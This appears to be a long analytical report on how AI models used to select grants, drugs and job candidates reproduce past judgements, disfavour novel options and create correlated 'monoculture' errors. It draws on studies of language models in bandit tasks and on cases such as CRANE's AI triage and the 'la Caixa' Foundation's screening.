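The clearest case of prediction helping exploration is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes how Insilico Medicine's system analysed data from patients' tissue and identified a protein called TNIK as a new target. The company then used AI to design a compound that blocks it. The work before clinical trials took about 18 months, compared with the usual four or five years, and in an early Phase 2 trial patients' lung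 function improved more at higher doses. The system used biological data about the disease, which exist whether or not anyone has tried a drug, and had not learned from past drugs against TNIK.

Other programmes have learned from their rivals' results. Exscientia stopped developing a drug against the A2A target after a competitor's data suggested limited effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026). That probably saved Exscientia money, but the competitor still had to run the trial. AI may make such learning easier. *Artificial Intelligence, Alliances, and Innovation* (Lou and Rawley, 2026) found that drug firms with more AI resources developed more drugs through alliances, and that AI was particularly useful for exploiting information held by their partners. Alliances could reduce free-riding if partners share the cost of exploring as well as the results. But if AI only makes it easier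 to learn from what others have published, each company has more reason to wait for others to explore first.

Public money can pay for the data that no single company wants to collect. GEN's *Six Companies Worthy of Note in AI Drug Discovery* reports that a US government research agency awarded up to $27 million to Phare and the Collins Lab to develop new classes of antibiotics with AI. The plan includes 15 new candidates for preclinical research, millions of new data points for training models, and an open database for other researchers.

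## Grant review: models that reproduce past judgements

Research funders rarely get as clear a result as drug companies, which eventually find out whether a drug works. People can still learn from a failed project, and a successful one can go unnoticed for a decade. Anyone building a model to select grants therefore has to choose a proxy for success, and the usual proxies all incorporate someone's earlier judgement.

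### Scores, awards and citations

Reviewers' scores are the easiest training labels to collect. A funder has them for every proposal that went to review, including those it rejected, so a model trained on them mostly avoids the problem of selective labels. But scores are opinions, and if reviewers mark down a kind of proposal that would have done well, the model learns to do the same. Training it on more scores from the same reviewers only makes it reproduce their mistake more accurately.

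Award decisions reflect the funder's preferences as well as the reviewers'. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 applications, in which an AI system did about as well as generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals that had won funding. It also ranked a whole pool of applications for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the standard process. However, in a test like this, preferring a better proposal that the funder turned down counts as a mistake.

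Citations may seem more independent because they come from other scientists, but they take years to build up, and unfunded projects have none.

The information in a proposal can also perpetuate past decisions. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two hypothetical researchers. One wants to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers and would have to spend the first year creating the conditions for the research. The other wants to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably judge the second project more feasible every time, and the first language would remain poorly studied for lack of earlier research. Trattner and LaRosa expect panels to rely more on preliminary data and track records now that AI can polish anyone's prose. A selection model could learn the same preference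 even without seeing applicants' names, since proposals include preliminary results.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

Human reviewers were wary of novelty before anyone trained a model on their scores. The best evidence comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment within a grant competition at a leading American medical school. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 proposals drawn at random from a pool of 150. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its medical keywords that had never appeared together in the earlier literature.

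Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The second result is hard to explain as experts favouring their own field. Random assignment makes it unlikely that novel proposals went to stricter evaluators. Highly novel proposals might be worse on average, so the experiment doesn't show that the evaluators were wrong.

In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied how often research articles from 2001, across all disciplines, were cited after publication. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored unlikely combinations higher. Citation counts varied more among highly novel papers. These papers were more likely than others to be among the most-cited 1% in the long run, but less likely to be among the top-cited papers in the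 first few years. Much of their recognition came from other fields.

A model trained on early citations could therefore learn to treat novelty as a bad sign, while one trained on the same papers' citations fifteen years later could learn to treat it as a good sign. A funder that waited that long would have a better measure of success but much older data. These papers had also already passed selection by funders and journal editors. If funders and editors hold novel work to a higher standard, the novel papers that are published will be better than the average novel proposal, so the study can't show how well rejected proposals would have done.

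Like inconsistent recruiters, reviewers who disagree give unusual proposals a chance that a model might not. Suppose 30% of reviewers would support an unusual proposal, and it needs support from two out of three. It has about a 22% chance of getting through, whereas a model trained to predict the usual verdict would reject it every time.

### DELPHI and early signs of impact

*Learning on Knowledge Graph Dynamics Provides an Early Warning of Impactful Research* (2021), by Weis and Jacobson at MIT, presented DELPHI, a system intended to improve on citation counts. It uses information about papers, their authors and journals, and how the citation network around each paper grows. DELPHI learned from biotechnology papers published between 1980 and 2019 which early patterns tend to precede later importance. A paper counted as important if it ranked in the top 5% on a measure of how central it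 became in the network, adjusted for its age.

In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 landmark biotechnologies. Weis and Jacobson proposed using it to help build diversified funding portfolios, and argued it could find important papers that a simple citation count would miss. Critics objected that a system trained on citation patterns would favour the people and places that already get attention.

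Both could be right, because a system can find a paper that few people have cited yet partly because its authors are already well connected. The 19 out of 20 shows only that DELPHI rarely missed technologies that became important. The test couldn't include any that might have become important if someone had funded them. DELPHI also needs a published paper and some reaction to it, so it comes too late for a proposal that a funder has already rejected.

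Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra had warned about such systems four years earlier, in *Data-Driven Predictions in the Science of Science* (2017). They worried that funders and universities would use publication databases to score proposals and young researchers automatically, and that the predictions would then influence the science they were predicting. If a funder supports the lines of research that a system like DELPHI picks, more scientists will work on them and cite the original papers, and the prediction will look correct. Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra did not measure this effect. DELPHI's test can't show whether it occurs, because the test used papers from before anyone could have acted on DELPHI's predictions.

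The risk also depends on what a funder uses the tool for. According to *AI enters the grant game, picking winners*, Imperial College London built an AI tool to find promising climate research close to commercial use. The tool led to an unexpected offer of £35,000 for Sadler, who was engineering bacteria to turn disposable cutlery into acetone. A tool like this finds extra people to fund and doesn't reject anyone's application, but it won't find many early-stage ideas because it looks for work close to the market.

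### Six language models and 2,267 proposals

Few researchers have been able to test language models on real grant proposals, because funders usually keep rejected proposals and reviewers' scores confidential. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested them on 2,267 applications from four open calls in 2023. The calls came from the social science council and the engineering and physical science council of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's research funding.

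UKRI kept the data on a secure system with no internet connection, so the researchers needed *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run offline. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, along with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3. Each model scored every proposal several times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

The raw scores were not much use, because the models gave nearly everything a similar and rather high mark. The rankings were more informative. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The largest Gemma model did best:

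| Rank correlation | Initial reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Model with one person's scores | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One person's scores with another's | 0.24 | 0.38 |

A funder using the model to choose between two proposals would pick the one with the higher average score from the initial reviewers about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

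A correlation of 0.26 is better than it sounds, because reviewers agree so little with each other. If each proposal had three reviewers, even a model that perfectly predicted the consensus of hundreds of reviewers would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the average of those three. The model also saw only the vision and approach sections of each application, while reviewers could judge the team and the budget too.

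The panel figures also need careful interpretation. Panel members could see the reviewers' scores and comments when they gave their own, which may partly explain why they agreed with each other so much more. They also scored only shortlisted proposals, which are harder to rank because they are all fairly good.

None of the six models was close to the strongest available when the results came out, so the correlations are weak evidence of what AI can do now. Thelwall and colleagues also summarise an earlier test by Sandström and Thelwall, in which the same Gemma model ranked 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. Its rankings matched the experts' better when it read only titles and summaries (0.33) than when it read the full text (0.24). With so few proposals, the difference could be due to chance, but the result gives little reason to think the model was judging the details of the methods.

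### What agreement with reviewers can't show

A model that is better at judging proposals might agree with reviewers more, or it might agree with them less because it notices good proposals they overlook. Its correlation with reviewers' judgements therefore can't show whether it is better at judging proposals or only at imitating reviewers.

Suppose a funder has ten proposals, two of them unusual, and can fund three. The best proposal is unusual, and so is the fifth best. Reviewers rank the eight familiar proposals in the right order but put each unusual one three places too low. Here is how three imaginary models would do:

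| Model | Correlation with reviewers | Funds the best proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the reviewers' ranking | 1.00 | No |
| Puts the unusual proposals even lower, in seventh and last place | 0.89 | No |
| Ranks all ten correctly | 0.85 | Yes |

The perfect model has the lowest correlation. A funder that chose the model that agreed most with its reviewers would pick one of the other two and prefer a model that exaggerates the reviewers' mistake to one that corrects it.

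Checco and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model that closely matches reviewers may simply be reproducing their biases (cited in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). Checco and colleagues therefore suggest using such models to find those biases rather than to replace reviewers.

Thelwall and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the average reviewer score as the best available answer, and that nobody knows how well reviewers choose the best proposals. They also suspect that people would be more open than a language model to research on a new problem, such as a new virus, or more willing to protect variety within a field. They didn't test this, and it may be less true of newer models.

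A model that scored originality separately would have the same problem. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a UKRI-funded plan to test specialist AI agents that score criteria such as originality. If researchers judge those agents by whether they match reviewers' views of originality, the test will again reward imitation. To find out whether a model can identify good unusual work, a funder would have to support some proposals that the model rated highly and reviewers didn't, and see how they turned out.

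### CRANE rejects half its proposals

Rising application numbers give funders a strong practical reason to want automatic screening. Since soon after the launch of ChatGPT, applications have risen by 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships and by 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* Its co-author James Wilsdon thinks AI-written applications probably account for much of the increase.

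In June 2026, CRANE, a British cyber security research network, invited proposals for pilot projects and warned applicants that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment. It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The call welcomed "speculative and adventurous" proposals for projects of up to nine months and offered about £580,000 in total, enough for 11 awards at the maximum of £50,000 (CRANE, 2026). ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity* reports that the University of Oxford leads the network and that one of UKRI's councils gave it £6 million.

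In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any person read them. Those proposals never reached the panel, so the promise about it did little for their applicants. Nobody checked the rejections until academics complained. In October, CRANE promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

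This is clear evidence of deference, but it does not by itself show that CRANE lost novel research, because the rejected half may have been no more unusual than the rest. CRANE was also a new network holding its first main call, so its AI tool can hardly have learned from CRANE's past successes. Any preference for familiar work would have had to come from the model's general training or from CRANE's instructions.

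The second review could provide some of the missing evidence if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected. Suppose CRANE makes 12 awards. If the AI was no better than a coin toss, about six should go to proposals it rejected. If only one or two do, that would be fairly strong evidence that the AI and the reviewers select for similar qualities. To learn about novelty, someone would also have to measure how closely each proposal resembled earlier work, as Qian and colleagues did with American grants.

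### The second look at "la Caixa"

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has people check every proposal that its models want to reject. Its main health programme funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal, receives 500 to 700 applications in a typical year and supports roughly one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, several of whom work for the foundation, explain how the screening works:

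1. Three language models read the full text of each proposal. The foundation has trained them on earlier proposals and their review scores.
2. Each model puts the proposal into a bottom, middle or top class.
3. If all three choose the bottom class, two experienced evaluators look at the proposal.
4. If either evaluator has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full peer review like the others. Otherwise the foundation rejects it.

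The foundation first tried this in 2022 without acting on the results. All 546 proposals went through normal review, so the foundation could see whether the screening would have rejected any that won funding. The models flagged 116 proposals and the evaluators overruled them on 30, which would have left 86 rejections. One of those 86 won funding.

If the foundation funded about 5% of proposals that year, the screening would have lost one award out of about 27. Rejecting 86 proposals at random would have lost about four. So the screening did much better than chance and would have saved nearly a sixth of the reviewing. But the lost project was very different from what usually wins in the programme, which is the kind of mistake to expect from a model trained on past scores. Two people had also agreed to reject it. The evaluators also wanted to reject another unusual project, which the models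 had not flagged and which went on to win funding.

The foundation tells its evaluators that the models may flag a proposal for being too innovative, and that their job is to recognise the value of such a proposal. The evaluators worried that knowing a proposal had been flagged would prejudice them. The foundation replied that a quick check for reasonable doubt only makes sense if they know about the flag, and that wrongly sending a weak proposal to review does much less harm than wrongly rejecting a good one.

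Evaluators often overrule the models. They rescued 35 of 98 flagged proposals in 2023 and 46 of 122 in the 2025 round, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The foundation rejected the other 76 in 2025, from a total of 714 applications. Recruiters in Cowgill's experiment accepted the algorithm's choices far more readily, though they were checking candidates it had approved. None of the proposals rescued in 2022 or 2023 won funding, so the evaluators have not yet shown that they can identify unusual projects that deserve it.

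The foundation can no longer count its mistakes as it did in 2022, because proposals rejected at the screening stage never get a full review. The models are due to be retrained every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that, as the system evolves, these rejected proposals will be used as examples of the bottom class even though they have no review score. If the models flagged eight unusual proposals and the evaluators confirmed five of the rejections, the next models would be trained on five more unusual proposals labelled as bad, none of which a peer reviewer had read. Proposals that the evaluators decided not to reject would still get real scores, which limits the damage.

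### The European ban and UKRI's trials

The European Research Council (ERC) has barred its reviewers from this kind of screening. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, published by the ERC in March 2026, prohibits panel members and outside reviewers from delegating any part of the evaluation to AI. They may not use a model, even one running privately on their own computer, to summarise a proposal, judge its novelty, write a first draft of a review or check whether a review has missed something important. They may use AI to improve their language or look up information about a topic.

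Under these rules, a person has to read a proposal before the ERC can reject it on its merits. That preserves disagreement between reviewers if they follow the rules, but the ERC would find it hard to check whether someone working at home does. The ban also doesn't give rejected proposals a second review or reduce any dislike of novelty that reviewers already have.

UKRI is moving more cautiously than the network it supports. Two weeks before the news about CRANE, UKRI (2026) announced eight changes to grant assessment, starting in October, as part of a plan to halve processing times by 2031. One is a test of letting its staff reject proposals before outside experts review them. The rejected proposals will have no reviewers' scores, so UKRI will be able to estimate how many good ones its staff turn away only if it sends some of them to review anyway.

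UKRI also plans to limit the number of applications to some popular calls, which could remove proposals even earlier. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, explains that this typically means a cap for each university, so universities must choose which proposals to submit. A UKRI-commissioned review found anecdotal evidence that universities have less experience with some parts of selection. UKRI would have no record of the proposals universities drop, so any selection model it trained later would not learn from them.

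UKRI will begin with a trial on past applications, comparing an AI system's conclusions with the decisions that people made. Nobody will lose a grant because of the trial. When the AI would have rejected a proposal that UKRI funded, UKRI can look at how the project went. It usually can't do this for proposals that it rejected but the AI would have funded, because most of those projects never took place.

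## AI advisers shared by many institutions

Most of the selection models described so far learned from one institution's records. A funder or employer can also ask a general-purpose language model to rank its candidates. Such a model learned from an enormous amount of text, which covers work that people published and praised far better than ideas nobody took up. Institutions usually don't feed their results back to the model, and many of them use the same few models.

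When a funder retrains its own model each year, new data can correct the model's mistakes or make them worse. A general-purpose model is not updated this way. If the funder ignored the model's advice and made ten awards to unfamiliar projects, four of which succeeded, the model would rate the next unfamiliar proposal exactly as before, unless somebody put the results in the prompt or published them in time for the developer's next model.

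### Ten employers and one model

*Shared-model dependence* means many institutions rely on the same or similar models and so reject the same candidates. Researchers often call this *algorithmic monoculture*, after farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

Suppose ten employers consider the same good candidate, and each has a 30% chance of missing her. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten miss her is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all follow one model with a 30% chance of missing her, the chance that all ten miss her is 30%. In both cases seven employers spot her on average, so no employer would notice a difference by checking its own accuracy.

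Sharing a model can also help institutions learn, if the model uses everyone's results. In an earlier example, a hundred funders each tried five unfamiliar projects, and bad luck put about 34 of them in lock-out. If all hundred had followed a model trained on one funder's five projects, there would have been a 34% chance that every one of them rejected the better option. If the model had been trained on the pooled results of all 500 projects, that chance would have been a few in a million.

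A language model can draw on text about far more than five projects. But published text is a poor substitute for pooled results, because failures often go unreported and unfunded projects produce no results.

### A more accurate model that leaves both firms worse off

Employers may all choose the same model even when this harms them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this can happen with two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters are equally accurate and judge independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

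In a simplified version, there is one outstanding candidate. A recruiter ranks her first 70% of the time and the algorithm does so 85% of the time. Otherwise they rank her too low for either firm to hire her. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

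Suppose two firms want to hire the same candidate. Each firm's recruiter has a 70% chance of spotting her, and an algorithm available to both firms has an 85% chance. Each firm is more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, whichever method the other firm uses, so both use it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, compared with 45.5% if both had kept their recruiters. The chance that anyone hires her falls from 91% to 85%, because the algorithm misses her for both firms at once, whereas the second firm's recruiter would still have a 70% chance of spotting her after the first firm's recruiter had missed her.

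Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after the other must do better when the other firm used a less accurate ranking. A sufficiently good algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, both firms gain from sharing an algorithm that finds the candidate more than 91% of the time.

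*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose their advice freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would produce. In the example, the best arrangement is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its recruiter. One of them then hires the candidate 95.5% of the time, so sharing the algorithm lowers that rate by about 11%.

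This limit may not hold for unusual candidates. It assumes that every source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An adviser that usually ranks strong unusual candidates below mediocre familiar ones violates that assumption, and if its advice is wrong enough, the loss has no limit. The calculation also covers only one round of hiring, so it leaves out anything the firms might have learned for the next one.

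### The same number of jobs

The ten employers who miss a good candidate will presumably hire someone else. Peng and Garg (2023) therefore argue in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that a shared model need not leave more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be hired.

In one theoretical model of a large job market, employers do better when they judge candidates independently. With enough firms, almost all the jobs go to the best candidates, even if each firm's assessments are poor. This is because a candidate needs only one firm to score her above its cut-off, and the highest of many independent scores is a good guide to quality. Firms lose this advantage if they all use the same AI model, but applicants who are hired can take their favourite job, because anyone who gets an offer from one firm gets an offer from all of them. Sharing an AI model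 also reduces the advantage of people who can send out dozens of applications.

The result for employers depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if firms occasionally make enormous errors, the highest score may come from the firm that made the largest error. Independent judgement can then do no better than picking at random.

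Exploration depends less on how many people get jobs than on whether every kind of candidate gets tried somewhere. If a hundred employers fill all their vacancies without hiring anyone with an unusual background, there will be no outcomes to show whether they were right to pass over such candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan think most objections to monoculture are weaker than critics suppose. One of their answers is to combine many assessments into an *ensemble*. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate assessments. They did almost as well when each firm used its own assessment, and worst when they all shared a single one. Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone would pay to build such an ensemble, since each assessment may need its own data. An institution could cheaply average the rankings of several language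 models, but this would help only if the models made different mistakes.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions with more possible answers, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree somewhat more often than chance.

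Models from the same company had more errors in common, but more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. An institution that switches from one leading model to another may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed that model's top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random and 75% if they had all used one model. Some of those 20% may have been unsuitable for the job. In another simulation, where each firm had one job to fill, firms did best when they all used the latest models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

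Those models date from 2024 and earlier. *Monocultural Biases*, which tested ten more recent open models, suggests that post-training also makes models more alike. It counted applicants as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred a rival. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase came from factors other than age, race or gender, probably because the models had become better at recognising relevant qualifications. That is an improvement, but it also means that fewer models are likely to favour an applicant whose strengths don't show up in the usual qualifications.

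### Four million real applications

The best evidence from actual hiring concerns an older kind of model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play short online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to recognise applicants who played like a group of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role.

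Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten. The models rejected 42% of applications on average. If every position had independently rejected applicants at that rate, about 3% of the first group and 0.02% of the second would have been rejected from every position. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied by position, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce when they used each position's actual rate.

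The pymetrics models mostly differed, but they all used the same game results for each applicant. Pymetrics kept those results for 330 days, so an applicant who played unusually in March could still be turned down for jobs because of it in December.

Some applicants would face repeated rejection under any competent screening, because they are weaker than others. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict, but the researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had less reason to agree about them.

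Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and each applicant passed at least 52. The differences between employers' models therefore preserved some variety. But applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 related positions, instead of 10, to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%.

Employers that share a language model can also give it different instructions and different information about their needs, which might create similar variety. That variety probably won't appear if they all paste in a standard job description and ask for the best candidates.

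### Language models in bandit problems

Shared advice would do less harm if the adviser sometimes recommended candidates that nobody had tried. Researchers test whether language models explore by giving them bandit problems in words. The prompt describes the options and the results so far, and the model chooses what to try next.

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and others tested how models fail to explore without special training. Their best prompt gave the model the average result for each option instead of a long history. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found that models settled too early on the best option so far and often failed to act on what they appeared to know. Extra training that rewarded good decisions increased exploration and narrowed the gap between knowledge and action.

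But training can improve a model's scores without making it explore more. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that trained models performed about as well as Thompson sampling and upper confidence bound methods, even on problems six times longer than those in training. Much of the improvement came from better exploitation, and the trained models were more likely than untrained ones to stop exploring early and fail badly. An institution that looked only at the average score would miss these failures.

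A model can choose two options equally often on average and still stick mostly to one of them within individual runs. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), two options each paid out about a quarter of the time over 100 choices. On average, people chose the first option about half the time, and so did DeepSeek at one setting. But DeepSeek's share varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.45 compared with 0.18 for people. The maximum is about 0.5, which would mean that every run stuck to a single option. Models almost always began with the first option listed, and an early win could keep them there. If many institutions gave the same model the same list of options, they could all end up favouring whichever came first.

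Lock-out can also happen when one option is better. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), AI agents repeatedly delegated tasks to one of two other agents. They were free to try either one at any time, but over 50 rounds they tended to choose the same one almost every time, and in many runs it was the worse one.

### What the options are called

An ordinary bandit algorithm ignores the names of the options, but a language model has learned what the words usually mean. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how much this matters using three options. The options had fixed results, such as 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to find the best.

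Each run received a score from 0 for always choosing the best option to 1 for always choosing the worst. In a task about recommending clothes, the model Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 when the options had meaningless names, about as well as an upper confidence bound algorithm. When the options were accurately named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", it scored 0.01. When the names of the best and worst options were swapped, it scored 0.90 and another model, OLMo, scored 1.00.

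The misleading names had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 0.22. It did worse, at 0.56, when general knowledge about what people wear in different climates made the names of the clothes misleading. Austin and colleagues ran each test only ten times, so the exact scores are uncertain. But the names an adviser sees when screening job applicants are much more like the clothes than like "Highest" and "Lowest". A famous university is usually a good sign, and a model that relies on this will often do well with little exploration. It could also keep choosing that university's graduates at an employer where other applicants would do better.

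The models explored much more when the scores were reported as −25, −50 and −75 than as 75, 50 and 25, although the gaps between the options were the same.

### Asking a model to explore

In the three-option tests, models that acted greedily by default tried clearly more of the options when Austin and colleagues warned them that names could be misleading and told them to explore. This usually improved the results when the names were misleading and worsened them when the names were helpful.

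The same instruction failed in a harder and more realistic setting. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven scientific search problems, such as finding the best of 1,728 recipes for a chemical reaction or the best of about 159,000 versions of a protein. On each problem, a model could try between 30 and 100 candidates in ten batches, and it saw real experimental results after each batch.

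The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but their choices stayed close to candidates whose results they had already seen. Even a greedy statistical rule chose candidates with more uncertain results than the models did. When a model's reasoning put more emphasis on exploring, its choices were no more novel. Telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration.

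The two studies' results probably differ because exploring is easy to define when two of three options are untried. With 159,000 proteins, the model first has to work out which ones would be informative. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models lacked this ability, not the tendency to explore.

A statistical tool that estimated uncertainty closed about half the gap in exploration between the models and the rules designed to explore. When the researchers also removed the past results from the prompt, so that the model could use them only through the tool, it explored about as much as Thompson sampling. The past results in the prompt seem to have anchored the model's choices. But the extra exploration did not reliably lead to better candidates, and the test covered too few problems to show when it would.

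None of the five models is among the strongest available, and newer ones may do better. The results suggest that a language model can easily recommend that a funder set aside two of its ten awards for unfamiliar projects, and can explain why. But if the funder then asks it to pick the two unfamiliar projects that would be most informative, it may choose ones that closely resemble past awards.

### Following the adviser and overruling it

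People can add the variety that a shared adviser lacks if they overrule it often enough, and the evidence suggests that how often they do so depends heavily on their workload. Positions in the pymetrics data received an average of 2,404 applications. Employers typically rejected applicants whom the model did not recommend, and Bommasani and colleagues think people could not feasibly have read every application. They cite earlier research on smaller applicant pools, in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants whom an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half.

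The way an institution asks people for a second opinion may also affect how often they overrule its models. The "la Caixa" Foundation's evaluators, who must look for a reasonable doubt, overrule their models far more often than Cowgill's recruiters overruled theirs.

None of these figures measures how often overruling a model gave an unusual candidate a chance. If a model rejects an applicant from a famous university and a recruiter reinstates them, the recruiter has disagreed with the model but learned little about unfamiliar candidates. A second opinion from another language model may also be less independent than it looks, because the two models' errors may be correlated.

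Even useful overrides can be too rare for one institution to learn from. Suppose a hundred employers follow the same AI adviser, which rejects a certain kind of applicant. Each employer gets 20 such applicants a year, and its recruiters overrule the adviser for one of them. One employer would need 50 years to try 50 of these applicants, but all the employers together would need only six months. Occasional disagreement could be very informative if somebody collected the results from all the employers. Usually nobody does, and a general-purpose model cannot learn from hires that its users never report.

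### What a capable adviser could add

The strongest reason to expect more exploration from language models is that they can use knowledge from outside an institution's records. The funder's own model must judge unfamiliar projects from five past awards. A language model may have learned from hundreds of papers about the method, and can consider whether the proposed experiment makes sense. In the tests by Akke and colleagues, scientific knowledge helped on average about as much as one extra batch of experiments, though the estimate was very uncertain. The language models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven problems, one involving materials for solar cells and the other short chains of amino acids.

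The same knowledge can also mislead models. In one chemistry problem, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided an ingredient that was part of the best recipe, whether or not they had tools or time to reason. A laboratory that used one model to check the other would not have caught the mistake, even though the two come from different companies.

If asked, a capable adviser that can run code could also calculate what an experiment is worth by comparing the likely cost and benefit of trying each type of proposal, or it could add an exploration bonus to each score. It could read every application in full and search for promising people who never applied. Human reviewers rarely have time to do either.

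Hedden and Raghavan agree that a shared adviser could explore as well as any bandit algorithm, but they doubt that its users would want it to. A recruiter who asks for the best candidates doesn't want a slightly worse one whose results might help other recruiters later. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help somewhat, because a firm can profit by finding good people whom the shared model overlooks. But the firm needs some way to recognise those people, and a research funder has no rivals to lose business to if it overlooks good applicants.

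Individual users will do some exploring for their own benefit, for instance by trying several ways of using an AI system to sort job applications. Banihashem and colleagues, who had such users in mind among others, showed that people who explore only for themselves can collectively give up on the better option. A developer whose model advises thousands of institutions could divide the burden of exploring among them so that each would hardly notice it, but the model would have to recommend some candidates who were not the best choice for the institution asking.

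## Ways to keep exploring, and what they cost

An institution can explore without waiting for the developer of its AI adviser. It can make a few choices partly to learn from them, and keep records that let it learn more from every choice. Most of these measures slightly reduce expected success today. How much the institution learns depends on details such as who is eligible and how long results take.

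### One reserved award a year

A *reserved place* is a selection an institution sets aside for a kind of candidate it has little evidence about, whatever the model's ranking. In the running example, the funder's model rates familiar projects at 30%, based on 200 awards, and unfamiliar ones at 20%, based on five. The funder could reserve one of its ten awards each year for an unfamiliar project.

If the true success rate of unfamiliar projects is 40%, 20 reserved awards will produce eight successes on average. Adding these to the old record gives 9 successes out of 25, or 36%, which is higher than the 30% for familiar projects. The funder can then move all ten awards to unfamiliar projects and gain one success a year. If the true rate is 20%, the reserved awards will produce four successes on average, two fewer than familiar projects would have.

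The average record would reach 30% after five reserved awards, but luck has too much effect on the results of so few. After 20, there is a 75% chance that the better type has the better record. If unfamiliar projects are really worse, there is a 9% chance that lucky results will make them look better. The funder would usually discover that mistake quickly, because it would then make ten such awards a year.

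The main drawback is that one award a year takes 20 years. More places shorten the test without making it more expensive. For a funder with 30 years ahead of it, the expected results are:

| Reserved awards a year | Years needed for 20 awards | Extra successes over 30 years if the true rate is 40% | Successes lost if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 2 |
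| 4 | 5 | 20.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 23 | 2 |

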